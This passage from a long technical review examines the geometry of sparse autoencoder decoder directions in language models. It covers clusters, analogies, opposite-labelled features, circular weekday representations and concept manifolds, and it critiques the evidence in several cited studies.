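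The restriction is weaker for individual features. Suppose A and B are both present at strength 1 in an activation whose total squared length is 100. The shear turns their sum from (1, 1) into (2, 1), which raises the total squared length to 103, so normalisation shrinks everything by about 1.5% more. The cosine between A and B has moved from 0 to 0.71, but the model behaves almost as before. Normalisation therefore makes Euclidean length matter to the network, but the angle between two small features can still change a lot with little effect on behaviour.

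Training also gives a reason to use the ordinary dot product. In the shear example, the squared lengths of the two directions and their two detectors sum to 4 before the shear and 6 after it, so weight decay would favour the original version. The SAE's reconstruction error is also a squared Euclidean distance, so an SAE trained on sheared activations could learn a different dictionary. Plain cosine is therefore a reasonable default for comparing decoder directions, but a finding that disappears under another defensible inner product, such as one that whitens by the covariance of the activations, would need further support.

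## Clusters, neighbourhoods and analogies in trained dictionaries

In the dictionaries that researchers have inspected, features about the same subject tend to have similar decoder directions. Researchers have found this by reading through the neighbours of individual features and by comparing whole dictionaries with random ones. It is less clear whether the differences between decoder directions are also consistent, which matters for a concept axis because it is an average of such differences.

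### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues explored the neighbours of several features across their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, measuring closeness by the cosine between decoder directions. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and features for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, including the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, were further still.

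Co-occurrence would predict roughly this order, since a text about the bridge is more likely to mention Alcatraz than Skye, but it may not explain every neighbour. Most features around one for immunology concerned diseases, immune responses or vaccines, while a separate group at the edge responded to immunity in legal and social contexts. Texts about vaccines and texts about legal immunity share the word "immunity" but little subject matter.

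The larger dictionaries split some concepts into more specific features, which Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. The SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the SAE with 4 million had two, and the SAE with 34 million had eleven, all close to the original direction. The larger SAEs also had features for some new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the smallest SAE.

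The number of features on a theme that rank high along a concept axis depends partly on how finely the SAE split that theme. Eleven directions that lie close together will have similar projections on most axes, so a concept that takes one place near the top of a ranking in a small dictionary could take eleven in a large one. Retraining can also change a feature's neighbours. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that features from SAEs with different random seeds matched less closely as the dictionaries grew.

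These neighbourhoods are illustrations rather than a test, because Templeton and colleagues picked the central features and judged relatedness by reading. Someone who already knows that two features are close can usually think of a connection between them. A blind comparison, in which the judge sees the ten nearest features mixed with ten random ones, would be more convincing. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the Golden Gate Bridge example, since the dictionary has millions of features covering many subjects.

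### Maps in two dimensions

Papers often present neighbourhoods as a flat map, made with an algorithm such as t-SNE or UMAP that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Such maps can show clear clusters even when the points are almost equally far apart. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace the problem to how t-SNE measures closeness. It gives point j a weight as a neighbour of point i equal to

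exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

divided by the sum of these terms over all of i's possible neighbours, where σᵢ sets the scale around point i. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which the division cancels, so the map does not change.

t-SNE is poorly suited to decoder directions because it can make slightly separated groups look tight and far apart. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Suppose features in the same group have a cosine of 0.1 and features in different groups have a cosine of 0. Their squared distances are then 1.8 and 2.0, which differ by about 10%. Subtracting 1.7 from both gives 0.1 and 0.3, and t-SNE draws the same map from these values as from the originals.

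Bergam and colleagues also took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and produced completely different maps by changing the distances by about 1%. They chose those changes deliberately, so a random dictionary would not necessarily look clustered. Adding a constant leaves the order of the distances intact, so a map may correctly show which features are nearest while greatly exaggerating how near they are. The proof covers t-SNE but not UMAP, which Templeton and colleagues used for their maps. Their lists of neighbours come from cosines and don't depend on a map.

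### Features that fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure in SAE dictionaries at three scales, which they named after atoms, brains and galaxies. At the middle scale, they asked whether features that are active in the same passages also have similar decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, through Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12. In each block of 256 tokens, they recorded which features had an activation above 1.

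Their best measure of firing together was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither fires, m₁₀ the number in which only the first fires, and m₀₁ the number in which only the second fires. The first feature fires in a₁ blocks and does not fire in a₀, and b₁ and b₀ are the same counts for the second. If two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, we would expect them to fire together in 10 blocks by chance, which gives a φ of 0. If they fire together in 50 blocks, φ is 0.44.

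Li and colleagues then sorted the features into groups, which they call lobes, using only these coefficients and not the decoder directions. With two lobes, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Four other measures of features firing together all recovered the code and mathematics lobe.

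They grouped the features a second time, by the cosines between decoder directions, and measured how well this grouping agreed with the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level they got after shuffling the cosine-based labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on a held-out 20% of features. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random unit vectors.

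These numbers clearly show that a link exists, but a count of standard deviations does not measure its strength. With 16,000 features, even a weak link would be many standard deviations from chance. The lobes are also very coarse. If all the features for code shared one small component and their decoder directions were otherwise random, the classifier could use that component to beat chance by a wide margin. An appendix gives finer evidence. A feature's nearest neighbours by cosine had higher phi coefficients with it than random features did, although the effect was smaller at layer 0 than at layer 12.

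Part of the link could come from the SAE itself. If two features have similar encoder directions as well as similar decoder directions, an activation that switches one on will often switch on the other. Counting only the blocks in which the two features fire on different tokens would reduce this effect.

Even a strong link would be about topics, and an axis needs something more specific. Consider features for heatwaves, mild spells and frost, all of which fire in weather reports. Write each decoder direction as

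dᵢ = t + rᵢ

where t is a component common to weather features and rᵢ is what distinguishes feature i from the others. If t has a squared length of 0.3, and the remainders are at right angles to t and to one another, any two of these features have a cosine of 0.3. That is about fourteen times the standard deviation for random directions in this model, so the weather cluster would be obvious.

An axis from cold words to warm words removes most of t, since both lists of words are about temperature. A feature's projection then depends on rᵢ, and the cluster is no evidence about rᵢ. The cluster would be just as clear if the axis placed frost at the warm end and heatwaves in the middle. Finding that features on the same topic lie close together is therefore a weaker result than finding that they are ordered by a property. To support an ordering, a study would have to compare the projections of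 features within one cluster with an independent measure, such as the temperature of the weather they respond to.

### The shape of the whole dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder directions as a cloud of points and tested whether it is equally wide in every direction. They computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's main axes. If the directions were random, the largest eigenvalues would all be similar, but they fell roughly as a power law, with the k-th largest eigenvalue proportional to k^(−α).

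| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Exponent α | 100th eigenvalue as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 33% |
| 12 | 0.47 | 11% |
| 24 | 0.25 | 32% |

The shares in the last column follow from the exponents. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the share would be about 90%. The decline was also steeper for decoder directions than for the model's activations. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer directions, but they did not test this, and they say they have not explained why the structure forms.

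Because of this uneven shape, evenly spread random directions are too lenient a baseline for some axes. The standard deviation of a dictionary's projections on an axis u is √(uᵀCu), where C is the covariance matrix of the decoder directions. At layer 12, this standard deviation is about three times as large along the widest direction of the cloud as along the hundredth widest. An axis near the widest direction would therefore have much higher cosines at the top of its ranking, whatever concept it stood for.

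Li and colleagues also estimated how clustered the cloud is beyond what its covariance implies. They report strong clustering, but their account of how it varies across layers is inconsistent. They say that clustering is strongest in the middle layers and also that their clustering score is lowest there, although a higher score is supposed to mean more clustering.

A different measure of departure from randomness covers more models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, computed the leverage of each feature,

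hᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ

where D is the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. Leverage is low for a feature in a crowded part of the space. The best linear detector for feature i still picks up interference from the other features, and the squares of these errors add up to at least 1/hᵢ − 1. Because the leverages always sum to the number of dimensions, total interference is lowest when they are all equal. Borobia and colleagues divide the least interference that a given dictionary allows by the least that any dictionary of the same size could allow, so a ratio of 1 means that the leverages are equal.

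Random dictionaries had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The study's 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from a model's feed-forward blocks ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, with the highest value at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. The study also compared SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2-135M, with SAEs trained in the same way on a copy with random weights. Across all ten layers, the ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy and at least 1.0105 for the real model. SAE training alone thus accounts for little of the unevenness, although this conclusion rests on one pair of models.

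The ratio does not measure clustering directly. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of several copies of one set of perpendicular directions would have a ratio of exactly 1, even though every feature would have an exact duplicate. Their result is consistent with the uneven cloud that Li and colleagues found, but it is not evidence that the crowded features are related in meaning.

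The choice of baseline can determine whether a cosine looks different from chance. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) matches 16,384 features from a study of fine-tuned models with the closest features in a published dictionary for the base model. The average cosine of the best match was about 0.071, which the paper describes as slightly above the value of about 0 for random vectors. But zero is the average over all random pairs, and the paper kept only the best match for each feature. If the published dictionary also has 16,384 features, the best match among random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067, so chance would account for most of the reported alignment. Fewer than 1% of the features had a match above 0.3, which is well above the chance level.

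In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the geometry of an SAE affects how well it reconstructs activations. They studied SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B with prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements. They clustered tokens by their feature strengths and did not measure decoder directions. When they shifted the clusters to reduce a loss, the clusters moved apart as the reconstruction error fell. For months in GPT-2 Small, the average distance between cluster centres rose from 11.3 with the smallest shift to 16.0 with the largest, while the error fell from 58.1 to 48.7.

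Sun and colleagues conclude that greater separation causes better reconstruction. But they chose the shifts to minimise a loss that already included the reconstruction error, so the shifts would lower the error whether or not separation contributed. They also replaced the other term in the loss with one that rewards separation, but that term turned out to be almost negligible, so the loss was still mostly reconstruction error. In an SAE with shrinkage, raising all the strengths would by itself spread the clusters and reduce the error. A better test would move the clusters apart without using the error to choose the shifts, and then check whether the error falls.

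### Parallelograms and distractor directions

Analogies are more relevant to concept axes than clusters are. In the best-known example from word vectors, queen − king roughly equals woman − man, so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. An axis averaged from several such differences represents a relation only if the differences point in similar directions, though their lengths can vary. If the vectors from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern are parallel but differ in length, the four points form a trapezoid, and both vectors still share a single direction from country to capital.

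Li and colleagues searched for such shapes in Gemma 2 2B at the smallest scale they studied. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and clustered these differences, expecting each cluster to correspond to a relation such as country to capital. When they applied this method to decoder directions, they found mostly noise.

The method may have made this outcome likely. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are at right angles, the differences d₁ − d₂ and d₁ − d₃ have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain d₁. Two differences with no feature in common have a cosine of 0. A clustering algorithm could therefore group differences by the features they share, which would hide weaker similarities between differences that express the same relation.

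To find out why decoder directions formed poor parallelograms, Li and colleagues turned to the model's early activations on single words, reasoning that many early features correspond to single tokens. Using word pairs from an existing collection of relations, they again found that the expected parallelograms were usually far from accurate. At layer 0, the differences between paired words' activations varied mainly along a direction that tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", and this distorted the parallelogram. Li and colleagues call such directions distractors, though they could not always interpret them.

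They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes labelled vectors, here differences labelled by relation, and finds the directions that best separate the groups relative to the spread within each group. Projecting the differences onto these directions made the clusters much tighter and the parallelograms and trapezoids much more accurate. This improvement was in word vectors, and the search among decoder directions remains a negative result, although the paper's abstract presents the improvement as structure in the concepts that SAEs have found.

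There is also a problem with the improvement itself. LDA looks for directions in which differences with the same label agree, so it can create agreement that was not there before. Take four differences at right angles to one another:

| Difference | Label | Projection on (½, ½, −½, −½) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | country to capital | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | country to capital | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | singular to plural | −0.5 |
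| (0, 0, 0, 1) | singular to plural | −0.5 |

The two differences for capitals have nothing in common, yet they coincide after the projection. If the labels of the second and third differences were swapped, projecting onto (½, −½, ½, −½) would make the differences in each new group coincide too. Random differences in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the same thing happens with realistic numbers of pairs. As long as there are fewer pairs than dimensions, some projection will usually collapse each group to a point, whatever the labels.

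Testing on words that LDA has not seen would answer this objection. If LDA is fitted to the differences for Austria and Switzerland, the difference between Oslo and Norway should still land beside them. In the example above, a new difference at right angles to the other four would land at 0, halfway between the groups. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much of the tightening comes from the fitting alone. Li and colleagues report neither test. A simpler check for word length is to remove only the direction that best predicts it, without using any relation labels, and see whether the parallelograms improve.

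The distractor hypothesis is plausible, since the link with word length is visible without LDA. It is unknown how much of the later improvement came from removing distractors and how much from fitting the labels.

Even if parallelograms also hold for new words, they would still need an explanation. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four people, one for each combination of two yes/no properties, being a writer and being published. Their vectors must form a parallelogram if the space has only the minimum number of dimensions a linear readout needs to recover both properties exactly, but need not if it has an extra dimension. Trained embeddings don't allow such exact recovery, and the paper attributes their approximate parallelograms to co-occurrence statistics instead.

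*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that word vectors can also complete analogies through closeness alone. The usual test computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, excluding the three words in the question. In one of Linzen's three spaces, this gave the right answer 60% of the time. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word (here, woman) and ignoring the first two was right about 24% of the time overall and 70% of the time for plurals. Even moving in the opposite direction worked for 45% of plurals, because a noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour. When Linzen allowed the three words in the question as answers, the nearest word was the third word in 93% of cases.

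Feature splitting gives many features very close neighbours, so a search for analogies among decoder directions would need a nearest-neighbour baseline. An offset taken from one pair of features and added to a third should count as evidence of an analogy only if it finds the fourth feature more often than choosing the third feature's nearest neighbour does.

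## Whether a concept gets one line: opposites, circles and curves

Features with opposite labels do not usually have exactly opposite decoder directions (a cosine of −1). That would be the simplest way for a dictionary to match a concept axis, which treats its two named ends, such as warm and cold, as opposite positions on one line. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, do not fit on a line at all.

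### Features with opposite labels

In 2025, an informal study on an online forum compared 20 pairs of features with opposite labels. The features came from Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Where a concept had several features, the study compared every combination. The average cosine was close to that of 20 random pairs for both decoder and encoder directions.

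The study also searched the whole dictionary for the most opposed decoder directions. At layer 10, the lowest cosine was −0.99, between a feature for the word "Great" in phrases or titles and a feature for questions about measurements. At layer 20 it was also −0.99, between a feature for the beginning of a text and a feature for technical jargon. The labels in these pairs are not opposite in meaning. Random directions would reach only about −0.12, so chance cannot explain these cosines.

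Twenty pairs are enough to reject the idea that features with opposite labels reliably have opposite directions, but not to rule out a weak tendency. The study also used the labels to find opposites. A feature for hot food and a feature for cold weather have opposite words in their labels but are not two ends of one scale. Some labels may also be poor. One layer-10 feature, labelled as phrases for specific points in time, appears in three of the ten most aligned pairs, and its partners' labels concern medical diagnosis, data analysis and women's mental health.

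As a positive control, the study compared each feature's encoder direction with its own decoder direction and found average cosines of 0.72 to 0.76. These values are typical for Gemma. Liu and Deng report an average of about 0.8 across most layers of the larger Gemma 2 9B, and about 0.55 in early layers. Training pushes the two directions to align, because reconstruction gets worse if a feature's decoder writes something unrelated to what its encoder detects. The control therefore shows that the calculation can find a strong relation, but it doesn't show that labels can identify opposites.

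Feature labels carry some information about decoder direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) converted labels into text embeddings and found that their similarity rose with the cosine between decoder directions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This is evidence that direction tracks subject matter. It doesn't contradict the antonym study, because opposites share a subject and text embeddings usually place "hot weather" close to "cold weather".

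### Opposites at right angles

Opposite features can be at right angles and still define a good axis. Suppose the decoder directions for hot and cold split into a shared part t and a distinguishing part r, as those of the weather features did earlier:

hot = t + r, cold = t − r

With r at right angles to t, the cosine between them is

(‖t‖² − ‖r‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖r‖²)

The cosine similarity between the cold and hot features is −1 only if they share no component. If the shared component t is as long as the component r, which has opposite signs in the two features, the cosine similarity is 0. But the axis from cold to hot still lies exactly along r, and the two features project onto it at −0.71 and 0.71.

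However, any two unit vectors can be written this way, with t as half their sum and r as half their difference. If the features "Python error" and "hot" were at right angles, the axis from one to the other would also put them at −0.71 and 0.71. The positions of the two features that define an axis are therefore no evidence that it represents anything. Evidence has to come from other features, for example if "warm" and "cool" fall on the correct sides. Axes built from antonym words also need to be checked against words or ratings that weren't used to build them.

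### Where near-opposite directions come from

Later work offers an explanation for near-opposite pairs that does not involve antonyms. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied features that are active on a large share of tokens. It compared each feature with every other by multiplying the cosine between their encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions, and kept each feature's highest product. The product is near 1 when two features are nearly opposite in both encoder and decoder, but also when they are near-duplicates. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the paper found many pairs of these features with nearly opposite decoder directions. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma, at different layers and in two types of SAE.

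This is probably because a standard SAE feature cannot have negative strength. Suppose a quantity takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often along some direction d. A single feature with decoder direction d would have an average strength of 2. The SAE could instead add 2d to its fixed offset and use one feature with direction d for values above 2 and another with direction −d for values below 2. The strengths would be 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.2, so the sparsity penalty would be lower.

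The offset that minimises the average strength is the median. If the values were 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, the median would be 0 and the second feature would never be active. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a similar result, that the optimal SAE gives a variable one feature if it is zero more than half of the time and two opposite features otherwise. The theory also fits the observation that these features are never active on more than half of the data, since at most half of the values lie on either side of a median.

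The most opposed pairs in the antonym study could be of this type. That could explain their unrelated labels, because a label based on a few passages would describe a feature badly if it was active on a third of all tokens. But the study did not check how often its features were active, and rare features can also have poor labels because there are few examples to summarise.

An SAE can also learn only one feature where the model has two opposite ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model with known features, some of which the model had stored in opposite directions. In one case, an SAE direction lined up with one feature of such a pair and had a cosine of −0.9997 with the other. The SAE feature was active on every sample of the first feature and on no sample of the second. A researcher who counted any cosine near 1 or −1 as a match would conclude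 that the SAE had found both features, although it could detect only one.

### Allowing negative strengths

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that restricting features to positive strengths makes SAEs split a two-ended concept, such as male and female, into two features or lose one end. If the model represents the concept as αh, with α positive for male and negative for female, a standard SAE needs one feature with direction h and another with direction −h to represent both ends.

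This argument holds only if the two ends are opposite in the model. The constraint requires separate features for the two ends, but not opposite decoder directions. Each feature learns whatever direction best reconstructs the tokens on which it is active. If the model represents hot as t + r and cold as t − r, the SAE can learn those two vectors, whatever the angle between them. The antonym study suggests that exact opposites are uncommon among features with opposite labels, at least in the SAEs it examined.

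Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the encoder gives (3, −5, 1, 2) and k is 2, a standard TopK SAE keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. The second feature subtracts five times its decoder direction from the reconstruction. Their main example uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "man" or "woman". One feature had a positive strength on "man" and a negative strength on "woman", so a single decoder direction represented both words.

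Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK and two standard types of SAE on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. They also say that it outperformed the other two across the whole suite of probing and steering tasks, but in their table, which covers six tasks at two layers of each model, it has the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, ties in one and loses in seven. Its advantage is most consistent in removing spurious correlations, such as a classifier's use of gender to predict profession, where it has the best score in all eight comparisons.

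Zhu and colleagues also compared AbsTopK with the difference in means, which is the average activation on one set of labelled examples minus the average on another. They used both methods to steer two models to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK scored 81.3 against 80.6 for the difference in means at one layer, and 79.0 against 80.0 at another. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means scored 0.6 and 0.3 points higher. The two methods did about equally well in these tests, even though AbsTopK learns its directions without labels. The results do not show that the features have opposite meanings at their two ends, because steering towards refusal uses only one end.

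A single man–woman feature also cannot show how common such features are. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built another SAE with signed strengths and counted the features that were clearly active with both signs, on at least 32 tokens each. The share ranged from 3.9%, for an SAE on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, to 76.7%, for one on the output of a feed-forward block. The lowest value may be misleading, because they also report that their full-width SAE failed to reconstruct activations properly at that site. A feature that is active with both signs may still not have opposite meanings, and checking this would require examining the text on each side.

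### Reversing a direction

If a feature's reversed decoder direction stood for the opposite concept, subtracting a "happy" direction from a model's activations should make its output sad. The antonym study tried this with one "happy" and one "sad" feature from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It generated 20 answers to the question "How are you?" for each edit and had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compare their mood with unedited answers:

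| Edit | Happier | Sadder | No change | Changed mood partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add happy | 7 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Add sad | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Subtract happy | 3 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Subtract sad | 3 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Add both | 5 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Add sad and subtract happy | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Add happy and subtract sad | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Subtracting "happy" mostly had no effect, and it made about as many answers happier as sadder. Subtracting it while also adding "sad" gave 12 sadder answers, compared with 8 for adding "sad" alone, but with 20 answers a difference of this size could easily be chance. The combined edit is also larger, about 1.4 times as long as either edit alone if the two directions are at right angles, so adding more "sad" alone might have worked as well. The counts in the last row add up to only 19, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

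The hot and cold example suggests why reversing a concept's direction fails to give the opposite concept. Hot is t + r and cold is t − r, but the reverse of hot is −t − r, which negates the subject of temperature as well as the heat. So a negative projection of a steering vector on a "hot" feature would not by itself mean that the vector steers towards cold.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to label a decoder direction added to its activations, without seeing any text that activates the feature. On features it had not seen in training, its labels agreed with existing ones 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the test set. When they reversed some of the directions, the label "lessons learned" became "lesson plan" and "recent events and time" became "dates and years", neither of which is the opposite of the original label.

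The subtraction argument does not fully explain these descriptions either, since removing the subject of lessons should not leave "lesson plan". The model may have learned to describe ordinary decoder directions and given unreliable answers for reversed ones. Two almost unrelated features (cosine 0.002), labelled "accessing information or services" and "more information", both got descriptions about doing something when reversed. Meng and colleagues interpret such cases as corresponding shifts in meaning, but the model could also be giving a default response. Reversing random directions would help separate these explanations. Because the examples were selected, they can show that reversal need not give the opposite concept, but not how often it does.

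### Weekdays and months on a circle

The days of the week have no ends, since Sunday comes after Saturday and before Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for representations of this kind, which need at least two dimensions. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into parts that vary independently or parts that are used only one at a time. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, because two separate lines would then describe them. Breeds of dog would be reducible if each had its own line and only one was in use at a time. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

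Engels and colleagues searched for clusters of features using their decoder directions. In the simpler of two versions, they linked any two features whose cosine exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They reasoned that the sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around a plane, so that each point has one nearby, over a few directions that would have to be combined to represent most points. Neighbouring directions have high cosines, so a chain of neighbours can connect the whole circle, including directions on opposite sides. They then rebuilt the activations using only the features in one cluster and plotted the result.

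In GPT-2 Small, these plots showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 for irreducibility, and the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The circles clearly exist, but the search does not show that they are typical. Engels and colleagues had already found these three clusters by eye, and they could not explain why so few others had an interpretable shape.

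The cosines between features on a circle are weak evidence about their meanings. If the directions for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced in a plane, the cosine would be 0.62 between adjacent days, −0.22 between days two steps apart, and −0.90 between days three steps apart. Monday would then be almost opposite to Thursday and Friday, though these days are not opposites in meaning. The activations actually formed a shape closer to a cone, because they also varied along a direction for intensity. If all seven directions shared a component as long as the circle's radius, the cosines would be 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, and Monday would be nearly at right angles to Thursday.

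Projecting onto one direction also merges days that the circle keeps apart. On the flat circle, the projections on the Monday direction are:

| Days | Projection on Monday |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

The projection gives the distance from Monday but not whether a day comes before or after it. Similarly, an axis from December to June would give March and September the same value. That axis might still be useful as a measure of summer, but it would not be the model's representation of the month.

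Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125, respectively. They then fitted a circle to the activations on the starting day or month, moved an activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays.

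That circle came from prompts, but a further test used the plane from the weekday cluster of decoder directions at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. After the edit, the answer for the new day scored 2.0 higher than the original answer on average, compared with 2.6 higher for a circle fitted to prompts at that layer. At layer 6, without refitting, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.3 and the circle fitted to prompts gave none. This is good evidence that the model uses the plane obtained from the decoder directions, although only for one narrow task. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions, about what guessing would give, so having a circle in its activations does not imply that a model can do arithmetic with it.

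### Families of features along a curve

Many concepts, such as temperature, vary smoothly between two ends. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such families of values, which they call manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differed mainly in a temperature, age, colour or day, and found that the activations lay along curves or curved surfaces, with similar values close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's output also changed gradually.

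They distinguish three ways in which an SAE could represent such a family:

- **Compact capture:** the same small group of features represents every value, and their strengths act as coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each feature represents a small part of the curve, and different parts use almost entirely different features.
- **Dilution:** features cover overlapping parts of the curve, and no small group accounts for the whole.

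All three could give a good reconstruction, so low error is not enough to tell which one has occurred. Bhalla and colleagues first tested the account on synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. When they allowed very few active features, the shapes shattered. Capture was best at about four active features, and dilution occurred with more.

For Llama, they trained five types of SAE and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each family, they chose the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the family's variance the chosen features explained together. Under compact capture, this share should stop rising once the group has about as many features as the family has dimensions. It kept rising well past that point, which indicates dilution. Some excess is unavoidable because two features with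 non-negative strengths can reach only the wedge between their directions, and covering a full circle around the SAE's offset takes at least three. But this doesn't fully explain a plateau well beyond the number of dimensions.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the research took place, describes a temperature family in which a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. Each label is accurate for part of the curve. In the family of years, some features respond to the last digit, so they are active once every ten years, while others respond to the decade. Ranking years by a last-digit feature could put 1913 next to 1993 and far from 1914.

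Bhalla and colleagues also asked which measure would identify features that belong to the same family. They took three features each for colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. The cosine between decoder directions did not separate the families, and neither did the ordinary correlation between strengths. Two measures based on which features are active together worked best. One was the probability that a feature is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, which assigns a pattern of active and inactive features the probability

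p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The number hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for how much features i and j favour or exclude each other once the model has taken the other features into account. Features for cold and heat could have a strongly negative J because they divide one scale between them, so a strong coupling of either sign can indicate membership of the same family. When Bhalla and colleagues applied this method to a whole SAE, it recovered the families for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

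The failure of cosine here does not necessarily contradict the work on weekdays, in which clustering by cosine found the circles. That method needs only a chain of neighbours, whereas Bhalla and colleagues compared three features per family, which may be far apart on their curve. In the cone example above, features for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of 0.05 even though both belong to the week. The comparison by Bhalla and colleagues shows that low cosines do not rule out a shared family, but with only nine features it is too small to establish that clustering decoder directions generally fails.

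A half-circle shows what a single direction can miss when a concept does have two ends. Suppose five features represent temperatures along it, leaving aside any component they all share:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Projection on "hot" | Projection on "mild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Cool | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mild | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Warm | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
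| Hot | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Projection on "hot" puts the five temperatures in the right order, so an axis can rank a curved family correctly. If the curve bent further than a half-circle, the order near the ends would be wrong. Projection on "mild" gives freezing and hot the same value, so it would be useless as a measure of temperature.

Even when the ranking is correct, the mild feature has a projection of 0, the same as a feature for Python errors that is perpendicular to the whole plane. A projection near zero on a hot–cold axis can therefore mean either that a feature is unrelated to temperature or that it represents the middle of the scale. Projecting onto a second direction as well would distinguish the two cases. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shape of the family most faithfully by projecting activations onto the space spanned by three decoder directions.

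## Words on concept axes, checked against human ratings

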